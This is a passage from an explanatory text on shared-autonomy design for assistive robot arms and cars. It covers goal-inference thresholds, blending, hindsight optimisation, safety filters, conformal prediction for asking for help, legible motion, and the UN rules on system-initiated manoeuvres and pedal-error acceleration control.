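The simplest systems wait until one goal is likely enough and then act as if it were certain, which lets the robot plan the whole movement efficiently. Javdani and colleagues compared this approach with one that kept adjusting to the person, in a gift-wrapping task where people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot using the first approach waited until its prediction of the person's next box reached 50%, then chose a different box and stuck with it. People spent more time waiting for this robot and more time with their hands within 8 cm of it. But the results for total time were mixed, because this robot could use a better motion planner.

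The drawback is that the machine may not be confident until the person has almost finished. In a feeding task with three bites of food on a plate, a system that waited for a confident prediction took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach one and helped for only 31% of the time. Help can also start abruptly, since an arm with a 75% threshold does nothing at 74% confidence and takes over at 76%.

### Blending the person's input with the machine's

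Blending makes the change gradual. The formula that Dragan and Srinivasa use is

action = (1 − α) × human input + α × machine action

where the machine action is the movement the robot would make by itself towards the most likely goal. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. Suppose the user pushes the arm left at 10 cm per second, but the cup is also slightly ahead, so the machine would move the arm 8 cm left and 6 cm forward each second. With α = 0.5, the arm moves 9 cm left and 3 cm forward, about 18 degrees away from the direction of the push.

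In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, α rose with the machine's confidence, which depended on how close the arm was to the predicted object:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance to the object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. This is easy to compute, but it isn't a probability. If the prediction is wrong, confidence still rises as the arm approaches the wrong object.

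The designer also has to choose how quickly α rises. Dragan and Srinivasa's eight users tried a timid rule, which never took over completely, and an aggressive one, which took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum. They preferred aggressive help on hard tasks but were divided on easy ones. This may explain why, in earlier studies, You and Hauser's users preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complicated movement, while Kim and colleagues' users preferred manual control for tasks such as grasping. In a longer account, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on the particular user.

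Blending can stop the arm. If the user directs it left at 10 cm per second, the machine directs it right at the same speed, and α is 0.5, the two commands cancel out. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always get the arm moving again by changing their input, unless the machine exactly cancels every input or takes full control and keeps the arm still.

A more serious problem is that two safe movements can average into a collision. If a vase stands in the way, the user may steer around it on the left while the machine steers around it on the right. An equal blend of the two goes straight into the vase. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) points out that this can happen even when nothing in the scene is moving, and that it can be very hard to predict when. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), this happens because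 the machine plans its action independently of the person and combines the two only afterwards. Even a perfect model of the person would be applied too late to change the machine's plan.

### Averaging over every goal

Javdani and colleagues' method weights each goal by its probability and chooses the movement with the lowest average cost over all of them, rather than picking one goal. The arm can therefore help before it knows which object the user wants, as long as some movement is useful for several of the objects.

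The underlying problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a series of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's goal, while the software has the positions of the arm and the objects. Solving the problem exactly would mean calculating how each push the user might make next would change the belief and how the arm should respond, then repeating this for every later step until the end of the task. That takes too much computation for an arm that can move in any direction at any moment.

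*Hindsight optimisation* simplifies the problem by pretending that the arm will learn the user's goal immediately after its next movement. For each goal, the software works out what it would cost to make a certain movement now and then finish the task with the goal known. It then averages these costs:

expected cost of a movement = Σ P(goal) × cost of that movement and the best finish for that goal

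where Σ means adding up over all the goals. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues calculated these costs as if the user would stop steering and let the arm finish alone, so the software didn't have to predict the user's later inputs.

Suppose the cup and the plate are now both 30 cm ahead of the arm, the cup 30 cm to the left and the plate 30 cm to the right. The arm can move 10 cm, and the aim is to minimize the distance it then has left to travel.

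| Movement | Distance left if the user wants the cup | Distance left if the user wants the plate | Average with the cup at 50% | Average with the cup at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 36 cm | 36 cm | 36 cm | 36 cm |
| Towards the cup | 32 cm | 44 cm | 38 cm | 34 cm |
| Towards the plate | 44 cm | 32 cm | 38 cm | 42 cm |

At 50%, the best of these movements is straight ahead, which brings the arm about 6 cm closer to both objects. Heading for the cup becomes better at about 67%. This is lower than the earlier threshold of 75% because a short movement in the wrong direction is relatively easy to undo. If the arm is directly between the two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so it needs more input from the user.

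Because the method assumes the uncertainty is about to disappear, the robot never acts just to reduce that uncertainty. It won't move to a position where the user's next push would distinguish the cup from the plate, and it won't ask which one the user wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because the user's continued steering provides information anyway, and because they expect treating the user as a source of answers to be frustrating.

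In the first user study of the averaging method, reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup using both that method and blending. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less with averaging, but felt less in control. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer averaging), their mean answer was 2.90, though with so few people this preference for blending could be chance. One participant said they were a little faster with averaging but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

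Some participants who liked the method let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, which suggests that it was taking a route they wouldn't have chosen.

Preferences changed when the task was harder. In the feeding study, 22 able-bodied people lined up a fork above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so without help they had to keep switching modes. With the averaging method, eight of them never had to switch modes, and the group succeeded more often and finished faster than with blending or no help. They also ranked averaging above blending.

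The hardest part of this task was the first step, turning the fork to point downwards. Every bite required the same turn, so the averaging method could help with it at once. Blending helped only after it had a confident prediction, so it gave no help for most of this step. It was no better than unassisted steering for success, time or mode switches.

The feeding study also included a fully automatic mode, in which the arm chose the bite. It was the fastest mode, but one user complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked it below even unassisted steering, though the difference was not statistically significant. With the averaging method, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the arm kept returning to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

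### Letting uncertainty set the machine's share

A controller can also use the whole belief to decide how much control the machine gets. Genua and colleagues do this with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the goals:

entropy = −Σ P(goal) × log P(goal)

Dividing the entropy of the probabilities over goals by the logarithm of the number of goals gives a normalized entropy that runs from 0, when one goal is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. In the cup-and-plate example with β = 1, the normalized entropy falls from 1 to 0.53 after one left push and to 0.13 after two. With β = 0.3, it is still 0.78 after two pushes.

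Genua and colleagues' controller plans ten steps ahead and looks for a path that stays close both to where the user is steering and to the likely goals. The weight on the user's steering equals the entropy, and the weight on the goals is one minus the entropy. After two left pushes at β = 1, the goals would have a weight of 0.87. The controller considers only paths that keep clear of obstacles, so it doesn't average two safe movements into one that causes a collision.

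Twenty people used it to take items out of a container. They needed 4.40 seconds per item on average, compared with 11.22 seconds for a controller that helped only near the object and had to be given the target in advance. A third controller, which weighted the objects by distance, took 24.70 seconds. It was slow partly because the items lay close together and it sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong one.

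Entropy doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be, so this controller would take the same share of control whether an error wasted 12 seconds or broke a glass. Entropy can also be low when the controller still can't tell which goal the user wants. Suppose there are six objects, as in this experiment, and the controller has narrowed them down to two with a probability of 50% each. The entropy is 0.39, which gives the goals a weight of 0.61. Because the controller penalises the squared distance to each likely goal, it would pull the arm towards a point halfway between the two objects. That may help from far away, but close up the user would have to pull the arm back towards one of them.

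In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to set α instead. Their system, BRACE, has two parts. The first calculates the belief with a noisily rational model, and the second uses that belief and the positions of the robot and nearby obstacles to set α. Designers usually fix the first part before they train the second. BRACE uses the results of practice trials to adjust both, so it also learns which mistakes in the belief do the most damage.

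BRACE was 23% faster than methods that treat the two steps separately when the goal was highly uncertain. In another comparison, its success rate was 94.9% with joint training and 81.5% when the researchers kept the belief part fixed. Twelve people also tested BRACE by steering a cursor to targets among obstacles:

| Control | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
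| User sets α | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| BRACE sets α | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

On average, α rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 as the target became clear. The robot-arm tests used simulated users, so they show less about how people would react to an arm that behaved this way.

Joint training may also make the belief less useful for other purposes. Farhadi and colleagues found that well-calibrated probabilities could still lead the controller to help at the wrong moments, and joint training changes those probabilities to improve performance. The system may then no longer be right 80% of the time when it reports 80%. A designer who wants to apply a threshold such as 0.75, or use the belief to decide when to ask the user, would have to recheck the calibration.

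Both systems hold back when the goal is unclear, which protects the user from help toward the wrong goal. But in the feeding study, users most valued the early help with the fork, which didn't depend on knowing which bite they wanted. A good controller should therefore account for whether the possible goals require different actions, as well as how uncertain the goal is.

### Speed and the feeling of control

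In the feeding study, people felt less in control with each increase in automation, from unassisted steering through blending and averaging to full autonomy. Some of this could have come from the robot misjudging what they wanted. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) ruled this out by giving the robot the target in advance. Twenty-four people steered an arm towards objects with different values of α. Higher values improved their performance but reduced their *sense of agency*, the feeling that their actions control what happens. Even correct help can therefore make people feel less in control. The arm moved only while they were using the joystick, and they still set its speed, so the robot reduced their sense of agency just by changing the arm's direction.

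Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement, which was 18 degrees in the blending example. A robot could calculate this angle continuously and help less when it gets too large, although the angle reflects only one part of the user's sense of agency.

However, users don't always feel less in control when the machine does more. In Genua and colleagues' study, the machine's share of control averaged 0.68 with the entropy-based controller and 0.23 with the one that already knew the target. Users rated their own control at 5.65 out of 7 with the first and 5.80 with the second, a difference that was not significant. Gradual changes in control may have helped, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a small drop in the ratings.

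Who decides what the robot does also seems to matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate household robots with four levels of autonomy. Participants' sense of agency depended mainly on whether the robot acted by itself and whether a third party programmed or operated it. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of agency, even though it acted autonomously.

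A designer can include the user's sense of control in the decision to help. If a user would rather spend an extra second than have the arm take over, help has to save more than one second on average, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.81. At β = 0.3, two left pushes would then no longer be enough to trigger help. Users would value control differently, so a single setting is unlikely to suit everyone.

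### Safety filters

A safety filter can leave people more control because it corrects only inputs that would lead to danger. It doesn't have to know where they are going. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for a racing simulator. For the car's current position and speed, a neural network estimates V, the smallest future distance from the track edge or another car if the filter drove as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, even perfect driving can't prevent an accident. The network also estimates Q, which is the same distance if the car first carries out the driver's current input. The filter leaves the input alone as long as

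Q ≥ γ × V

where the designer sets γ between 0 and 1 to limit how much of the safety margin the driver can use up in one step. Otherwise the filter chooses the closest input that meets the condition. Suppose γ is 0.9 and V is 2 metres. An input that would leave 1.9 metres goes through unchanged, but one that would leave 1.5 metres gets just enough correction to leave 1.8.

A conventional *last-resort filter* does nothing until V reaches zero, and then takes over completely. Oh and colleagues compared the two types of filter by dividing 83 people into three groups, one for each filter and one with no assistance. All the participants knew that an AI system might help them.

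Drivers with the new filter had almost no accidents. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but the difference in collisions was not significant. The new filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the new filter's average correction was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305, on controls that each run from −1 to 1). Drivers felt more in control with the new filter than with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than with no filter. Frequent small corrections may therefore bother people less than less frequent large ones.

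A filter also needs no list of goals, so someone who wants to do something unusual gets the same protection as everyone else. It still assumes that the driver wants to stay on the track. That is reasonable in racing, but on a public road a driver may deliberately steer onto the verge to let an ambulance pass.

But the filter can't help people get what they want. In the cup-and-plate example, it could stop the arm from hitting a vase, but it wouldn't save any of the 4 seconds. Oh and colleagues' filter didn't significantly improve lap times either. It reacts only to immediate danger, and the researchers warn that drivers might rely on it and fail to develop their own skills.

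*Dreaming to Assist* (2024) describes a racing assistant that infers whether the driver wants to overtake or stay behind, or which side the driver wants to pass on, and helps with that. In tests with simulated drivers at a hairpin bend, it reduced collisions and helped drivers get further along the track when they wanted to pass on a particular side. Another assistant couldn't tell whether drivers wanted to pass on the left or the right, and pushed them to stay behind the other car. Those drivers got further along the track but failed to overtake.

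A designer can also combine a filter with any method that infers a goal. The filter prevents the worst results of a wrong guess, so the machine can help when it is less sure of the goal. In the full-glass example, a filter that reliably kept the arm away from the glass could cut the time lost to wrong help from 396 seconds to 12, which would lower the probability threshold for helping from 0.99 to 0.75.

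## Deciding when to ask, confirm or show what the machine believes

The robot arm in the cup-and-plate example can also ask the user which object they want. Asking takes time, so the designer can weigh it like any other action. Suppose the question and answer take 3 seconds and always settle the goal. Helping towards the right object then saves 4 seconds, so asking first saves 4 − 3 = 1 second overall, whatever the arm's initial estimate of the goal. Helping at once saves 16p − 12 seconds on average, where p is the probability of the leading goal. This is less than 1 second when p is below about 0.81, so the arm should ask in that case and otherwise help at once.

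| Time the question takes | Value of asking | Asking beats helping at once when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 s | 0.94 |
| 2 s | 2 s | 0.88 |
| 3 s | 1 s | 0.81 |
| 5 s | −1 s | Never worth asking |

Asking a 5-second question takes more time than the robot arm's help saves, so when the user's goal is unclear, the arm would do better to let the user steer. This holds even if a wrong guess would knock over a full glass, because letting the user steer avoids that mistake too.

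With β = 1, the first left push makes the cup 88% likely to be the goal, and the arm should help right away. With β = 0.3, two left pushes make it only 77% likely. In that case, helping right away is worth 0.3 seconds, waiting for a third push is worth at most 0.8 seconds, and asking a 3-second question is worth 1 second, so the arm should ask.

The margin is small, though, and wrong answers reduce it. If a share e of the answers sends the arm to the wrong object, because of a slip or a noisy room, asking saves an average of 1 − 16e seconds, which falls to zero when one answer in 16 is wrong. The calculation also leaves out the annoyance of being asked, which is one reason Javdani and colleagues' arm never asks.

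### Setting the threshold from past cases

A threshold such as 0.81 is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, and a language model's may not be. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, which uses past cases to decide when a robot should ask, through a method called *conformal prediction*.

In one of KnowNo's examples, a person asks for a bowl to go in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model writes several possible actions as a multiple-choice list, to which the system adds the option that none of them is right. The system then reads off the probability that the model gives to each option. The rest is simple arithmetic:

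1. Collect calibration examples, which are cases kept out of the system's design and for which people have marked the right option.
2. Give each example an error score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and choose a threshold. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. In a new case, keep every option whose probability is at least one minus the threshold.
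5. Act if one option remains, and ask if more than one does.

The right score to use is the 90th smallest of the 99, because the new case makes 100 in all. If the new case is the same kind as the others, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than that 90th score.

If the threshold is 0.75, an option needs a probability of at least 25% to be kept. An arm that assigns 65% to the cup and 35% to the plate keeps both and asks. At 77% and 23%, it keeps only the cup and acts, even though a 3-second question was the better choice in the calculation in seconds. Conformal prediction doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so the threshold would be the same beside a full glass unless the designer chose a stricter target.

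### What the guarantee covers

The options kept are guaranteed to include the right one at least 90% of the time, on average over new cases and over the possible sets of calibration examples. A particular set of 99 examples may be unrepresentative, so the true rate for its threshold will usually be between 83% and 95%. More examples would narrow that range.

The 90% guarantee covers all cases, including those where the robot asks, so the robot can be wrong more than 10% of the times it acts without asking. When there are only two options and the robot keeps both, it asks, and it can't have dropped the right one, so all the misses occur when it doesn't ask. If it asks in 60% of cases and misses in 10% of all cases, a quarter of the actions it takes without asking are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions, so a robot that asked every time would meet it.

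If each step of a ten-step task had an independent 90% chance of keeping the right option, the chance of keeping it at every step would be only 35%. KnowNo therefore scores a whole sequence by its least confident step and sets the threshold for complete tasks rather than single steps.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration examples. It does not apply when a robot arm calibrated on able-bodied volunteers is used by someone with a tremor, or when a robot calibrated in one kitchen is moved to another where people use different words for things. The person must also answer the robot's question correctly for the task to succeed.

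Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) gave the language model examples of sound reasoning about earlier instructions. Combining this with conformal prediction reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the same guarantee.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold during use. With a 90% target, each miss loosens the threshold nine times as much as each success tightens it, so in the long run there are nine successes per miss, even if the cases change. But the system needs feedback each time on whether it was right. A robot often doesn't get it, because a user may accept the wrong object without comment.

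*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applied an adaptive method to an assistive arm that learns to turn joystick pushes into more complicated movements. The method could detect when the arm's prediction of what the user wanted was uncertain. It couldn't detect whether the uncertainty arose because people wanted different things in that situation or because the training examples were imprecise. Asking the user would help mainly in the first case. In Jev-AD, by contrast, the designers fixed in advance the range of probabilities in which the car holds a command for clarification.

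### Confirming every request

A designer can avoid choosing a threshold for when to ask by having the machine confirm every request. The taxi in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* restates each request as one of its three instructions and waits for the passenger to say yes. Its language model is prompted not to offer alternatives, so a passenger who says no would presumably have to start again.

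The researchers tried this step on 33 written requests. The model always used the required wording and picked the right instruction for 32 of them, but it interpreted one request to stop as a wish for more careful driving. A passenger who was listening would catch that mistake, but doing so would take time in what might be an emergency. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres during a 3-second exchange. Nobody has measured how passengers respond to the delay, because in the driving tests the simulator issued the stop commands at fixed intervals, with no passenger to confirm them.

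If the machine misunderstands one request in 33 and each confirmation takes 3 seconds, passengers would need 99 seconds of answering questions to catch one mistake. If they said yes without listening half the time, that would double to 198 seconds. Confirming every request is worthwhile only if mistakes are frequent or serious, so it isn't worthwhile when they are this rare and only make the car drive slightly too carefully for a minute.

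Passengers asked to confirm every step might well stop listening, since the right answer is nearly always yes. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, so the figures don't measure how often clinicians dismissed an alert without reading it. But they do show that prompting people at every step often fails to change what they do, and a taxi passenger has less training than a doctor and probably less patience.

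The car could also begin a harmless action while it asks. If the passenger seems to want to stop, the car can ease off the accelerator during the question, which is appropriate whether they want a stop or just more careful driving. If the request is to go faster, the car can hold its speed until the passenger answers, since a few seconds' delay does little harm. Waymo's "Pull over" button avoids the question by letting the rider cancel.

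The taxi also gives passengers explanations for some of its actions after taking them. A second language model checks whether the car's latest action conflicts with the request, for instance slowing down when the passenger wanted to go faster. If it does, a third model gives a reason in a sentence or two, such as a traffic light ahead. The researchers found these explanations useful for significant conflicts but of little value for small changes of speed.

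The explanation may also be untrue. The model that writes it receives the request, the action and a description of the surroundings, but a separate neural network chooses the speed, and nobody can interpret how it does so. In one case the model wrote that the car was accelerating to merge with traffic, but the simulated road had a single lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes. A passenger who believed such an explanation would understand the car's behavior less well than one who heard nothing.

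### Motion that shows what the robot believes

A robot arm can reveal its belief without words by moving in a way that fits only one goal. Researchers call such motion *legible*. Earlier work on legible motion dealt with robots pursuing their own goals, such as one reaching for a part while a colleague watches. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to show users what the robot has inferred they want.

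When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, a user can't tell from a robot arm's first movements which one it is heading for. The shortest path to a tissue, for example, may also lead towards the cup beside it. The user therefore keeps steering to be safe. If the arm has wrongly inferred that they want the cup, they find out only when it is close to the cup.

Liu and colleagues score each movement by how clearly it points to the inferred goal:

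legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | best-fitting other goal)

Each probability comes from the noisily rational model. It is the chance that a user with that goal would have made the movement themselves. In the cup-and-plate example with β = 1, if the arm has inferred the cup, moving left scores 2 and moving straight ahead scores 0, because it fits both goals equally well. The arm then chooses the movement with the highest total of

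λ × legibility + progress towards the goal

where the designer sets λ. At zero the arm takes the direct route, and at higher values it swings to one side to make its choice obvious.

The system also gives the robot more control when it is confident and near the goal. The user's share of the movement starts at 60% and can fall to 20%. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, however confident it is. The system therefore treats letting go as approval, although a user might also let go to rest their hand or because they have given up.

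Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together on the far side of the screen. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which target it had chosen.

| | Direct motion (λ = 0) | Legible motion (λ = 5) | Very legible motion (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
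| Identified the robot's choice | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating of the collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With direct motion, people identified the robot's choice barely better than chance. The moderate setting produced nearly all the improvement, and some participants found the strongest setting too assertive.

Fifteen other people then used a real arm to reach one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, their joystick input fell by 27%, and their rating of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The task took 1.2 seconds longer (11.1 instead of 9.9), which is less time than a 3-second question would add, and the delay doesn't interrupt the user. But it occurs on every reach, even when the user has no doubts.

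These results show that people hand over control sooner when they can see that the robot has understood. It is plausible that they would also notice and correct its mistakes sooner, but this is untested. Liu and colleagues did not study cases where the robot was confident but wrong. They warn that the user might find it harder to resist the robot in those cases, because it would be moving assertively towards the wrong object with most of the control. A designer could reduce that risk by making the robot's early movement legible and keeping the user's share of control high until they have had time to react.

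Legible motion also depends on the goals being in different places. If the cup is on the left and the plate is on the right, a direct path already shows which one the arm is reaching for. If the user might want either to pour from a jug or to move it out of the way, no approach to the handle will show which goal the arm has inferred, so asking would work better.

### Three kinds of manoeuvre under UN Regulation 171

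A car has less freedom to show what it believes by moving, since a swerve that makes its plan obvious to the driver could also alarm people nearby. Carmakers use displays and sounds instead, and in many countries regulations determine when the driver must also confirm. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, contains the original rules for *driver control assistance systems*, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises (SAE Level 2). The rules took effect on 22 September 2024.

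The rules distinguish manoeuvres by the driver's role in starting them. A manoeuvre here means at least partly leaving the lane or the direction of travel.

| Kind of manoeuvre | How it starts | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it without a prompt | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver agrees | The car stays in its lane |
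| System-initiated | The system gives notice and then begins | The car carries it out |

For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system must have a good reason for the proposal, show it visually and allow enough time for an answer. After the driver has agreed, the car may not begin if the reason has gone or something is blocking the way. For example, if the driver agrees to overtake a lorry and the lorry then turns off, the agreement no longer covers the lane change. To reduce the number of questions, the system can ask about several manoeuvres at once if they form a connected series that the driver can understand.

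In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car notifies the driver instead of waiting for an answer, at least 3 seconds ahead where possible. At 130 km/h, the car covers 108 metres in that time. The car treats silence as consent, so a driver who doesn't want the manoeuvre has to notice the message, understand it and intervene.

Under all three arrangements, the car may not start a manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged, and the driver remains responsible. The 2024 text defines disengagement partly by whether the driver is looking at something relevant to driving. This excludes the dashboard, so a driver who looks down to read a proposal there counts as looking away from the driving task.

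### From confirmation to notice

The original regulation named system-initiated manoeuvres but left the detailed requirements for them blank. Two series of amendments have since added those requirements. The first made it possible to approve systems that start manoeuvres themselves, skip the usual reminders to hold the wheel, or both, according to *UN R171* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. That first series became binding on 26 September 2025, as the United Nations (2025) announced in a formal notice.

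A car's safety requirements depend on which version applies to it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring cars with such features to meet the first series or a later one, because the first series added the safety requirements that the original lacked. A separate amendment, presumably to the original version, removed mentions of system-initiated manoeuvres to prevent misreading. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the vote was 41 to 0.

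The second series extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways, and to periods when the car isn't prompting the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation that opposes the change, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that in practice this means hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on elsewhere, including in cities.

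The UN forum adopted the second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries that apply the regulation have six months from formal notification to object, and GlobalAutoRegs lists changes to the draft dated 11 June, so the second series could not yet be binding in early December 2026. It is likely to become binding around the turn of the year unless countries object. Until then, the first series is the latest in force.

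A draft supplement to the first series would have let systems stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on "highway-like roads" at up to 130 km/h, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In May 2026 China's expert objected that the idea didn't fit the country's road categories, and France's expert said it was meant only for the second series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The committee amended the supplement and sent it for a vote in November.

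### The dispute over notice

ETSC's main objection is that people become less attentive as a system becomes more capable, while the law still expects them to intervene in a split second. The driver remains fully responsible for a manoeuvre they didn't choose. Cameras can check that the driver is looking at the road but not that they are thinking about it, and the regulation's own introduction says that monitoring systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". ETSC also wants an independent EU agency to investigate crashes, in addition to the reports that manufacturers must already make to approval authorities.

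The change is partly justified by convenience, its supporters can argue. The regulation describes these systems as a way to increase comfort and reduce the driver's workload, and having to confirm every lane change makes them less effective at both. If drivers approve almost every proposal by habit, replacing their approval with three seconds' notice also loses little. Supporters can add that the second series strengthens driver monitoring, which Norway welcomed despite reservations about the rest.

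Evidence that the change is safe is harder to find. At the January 2026 meeting, China and Norway asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough to extend. The chair of the task force replied that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety problems, which didn't answer the question. The committee's chair said that the regulation should improve safety and invited countries to send data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway also worried that hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres comes too close to full automation.

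Asking for confirmation is still useful when drivers say yes out of habit, because even an automatic yes shows that the driver was awake and able to respond. Silence could come from a driver who agrees, is daydreaming or never saw the message. Ignoring a proposal also does no harm. For example, a driver who plans to leave at the next exit may be happy to stay behind a slow lorry. If the car asks whether to overtake, they can ignore it, but if it only announces that it will overtake, they have about three seconds to stop it.

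## Overriding an input the person may not have meant

Some mistakes leave no time to ask the person what they meant. A driver easing into a parking space may press the accelerator instead of the brake, then press harder as the car surges forward. If a wall is a metre away, the car has less than a second to determine whether the driver meant to accelerate.

Drivers who press the wrong pedal often don't realise it. *Variability in Circumstances Underlying Pedal Errors* (Jonas, Crump and colleagues, 2018) examined the crash recorders of four cars whose drivers hadn't recognised their error. All four drivers had a foot on the accelerator while they thought they were braking.

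Automatic emergency braking is unlikely to help when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a final draft specification for systems that deal with pedal errors, gives two reasons. Emergency braking gives the driver's input priority, so it doesn't hold the car back while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and its sensors are designed for more distant objects than a wall just ahead. According to the specification, current technology can't determine the driver's true intentions either, so systems for pedal errors rely on circumstances that suggest a mistake.

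### What Regulation 175 requires

UN Regulation 175 covers these systems under the name "acceleration control for pedal error". It took effect on 23 June 2025 (UN Treaty Collection, *United Nations Regulation No. 175*), and an amended version took effect on 11 January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Entry into force*, 2026).

Japan proposed the regulation, and its transport ministry, MLIT, summarises the amended test in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026). The tester places an obstacle 1.0 or 1.5 metres from the car and fully presses the accelerator. A car that starts from a standstill must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle.

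Without help, a car accelerating at 4 metres per second squared reaches about 10 km/h after 1 metre and 12.5 km/h after 1.5 metres. A 30% cut would reduce those speeds to 7.1 and 8.7 km/h, so the 8 km/h limit is stricter at the longer distance. The 30% cut also removes about half the energy of the impact.

The original rule covered only stationary cars. The amendment added *creeping*, the slow roll of an automatic car when the driver releases the brake, which many drivers use to manoeuvre into a parking space. The requirement for creeping cars is looser. They must avoid the obstacle or start suppressing the acceleration by the moment of impact, with no limit on the impact speed. Japan made corresponding changes to its own rules, and MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026) lists pedestrians as a new kind of obstacle, in addition to vehicles and walls, and small goods vehicles as a new category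 that must have the system.

Cars with a clutch pedal are exempt. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors involved automatics, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*.

ISO's draft, which is separate from the regulation, describes how a car could recognise a likely mistake. The system has to step in when all of these conditions hold:

- An obstacle is about 0.8 to 1.5 metres away in the direction of travel.
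- The driver presses the accelerator at least 90% of the way down, at a rate of at least 400% of its travel per second. At that rate a full press takes a quarter of a second.
- The car is standing still or moving at 30 km/h or less.
- Nothing suggests that the driver means to accelerate.

ISO recommends lowering the pedal rate to 100% per second, so that a full press could take one second, but only for cars that have good ways to avoid intervening needlessly.

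### How the driver can insist

Under the last condition, drivers can show in several ways that they mean to accelerate. In ISO's examples, the system allows acceleration if the turn signal is on or was on within the past two seconds, because the driver may be crossing the oncoming lane and would be in danger if the car were slow to accelerate. It also allows acceleration on a slope of 4 to 5 degrees. Drivers can insist by easing off the pedal slightly and pressing again, or by holding it down for three to five seconds. A car may also have a switch that turns the function off. According to MLIT, Regulation 175 requires a display while the function is off and sets conditions for it to come back on.

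These signs are useful only if they are much more common among drivers who mean to accelerate than among those who have made a mistake. The turn signal seems good evidence, since the driver usually operates it before touching the pedal. The other two are weaker, because a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may think the brake has failed and pump the pedal or hold it to the floor, as a driver who means to accelerate might.

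Holding the pedal down still has advantages as a way to insist. A driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing can break through one without having to find a switch. If the press was a mistake, the driver gets a visual warning and a few seconds to notice. But the warning alone probably wouldn't be enough. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues found that in crashes with signs of pedal error, more than half of the drivers pressed the wrong pedal less than two seconds before the collision.

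### Rare mistakes among many hard presses

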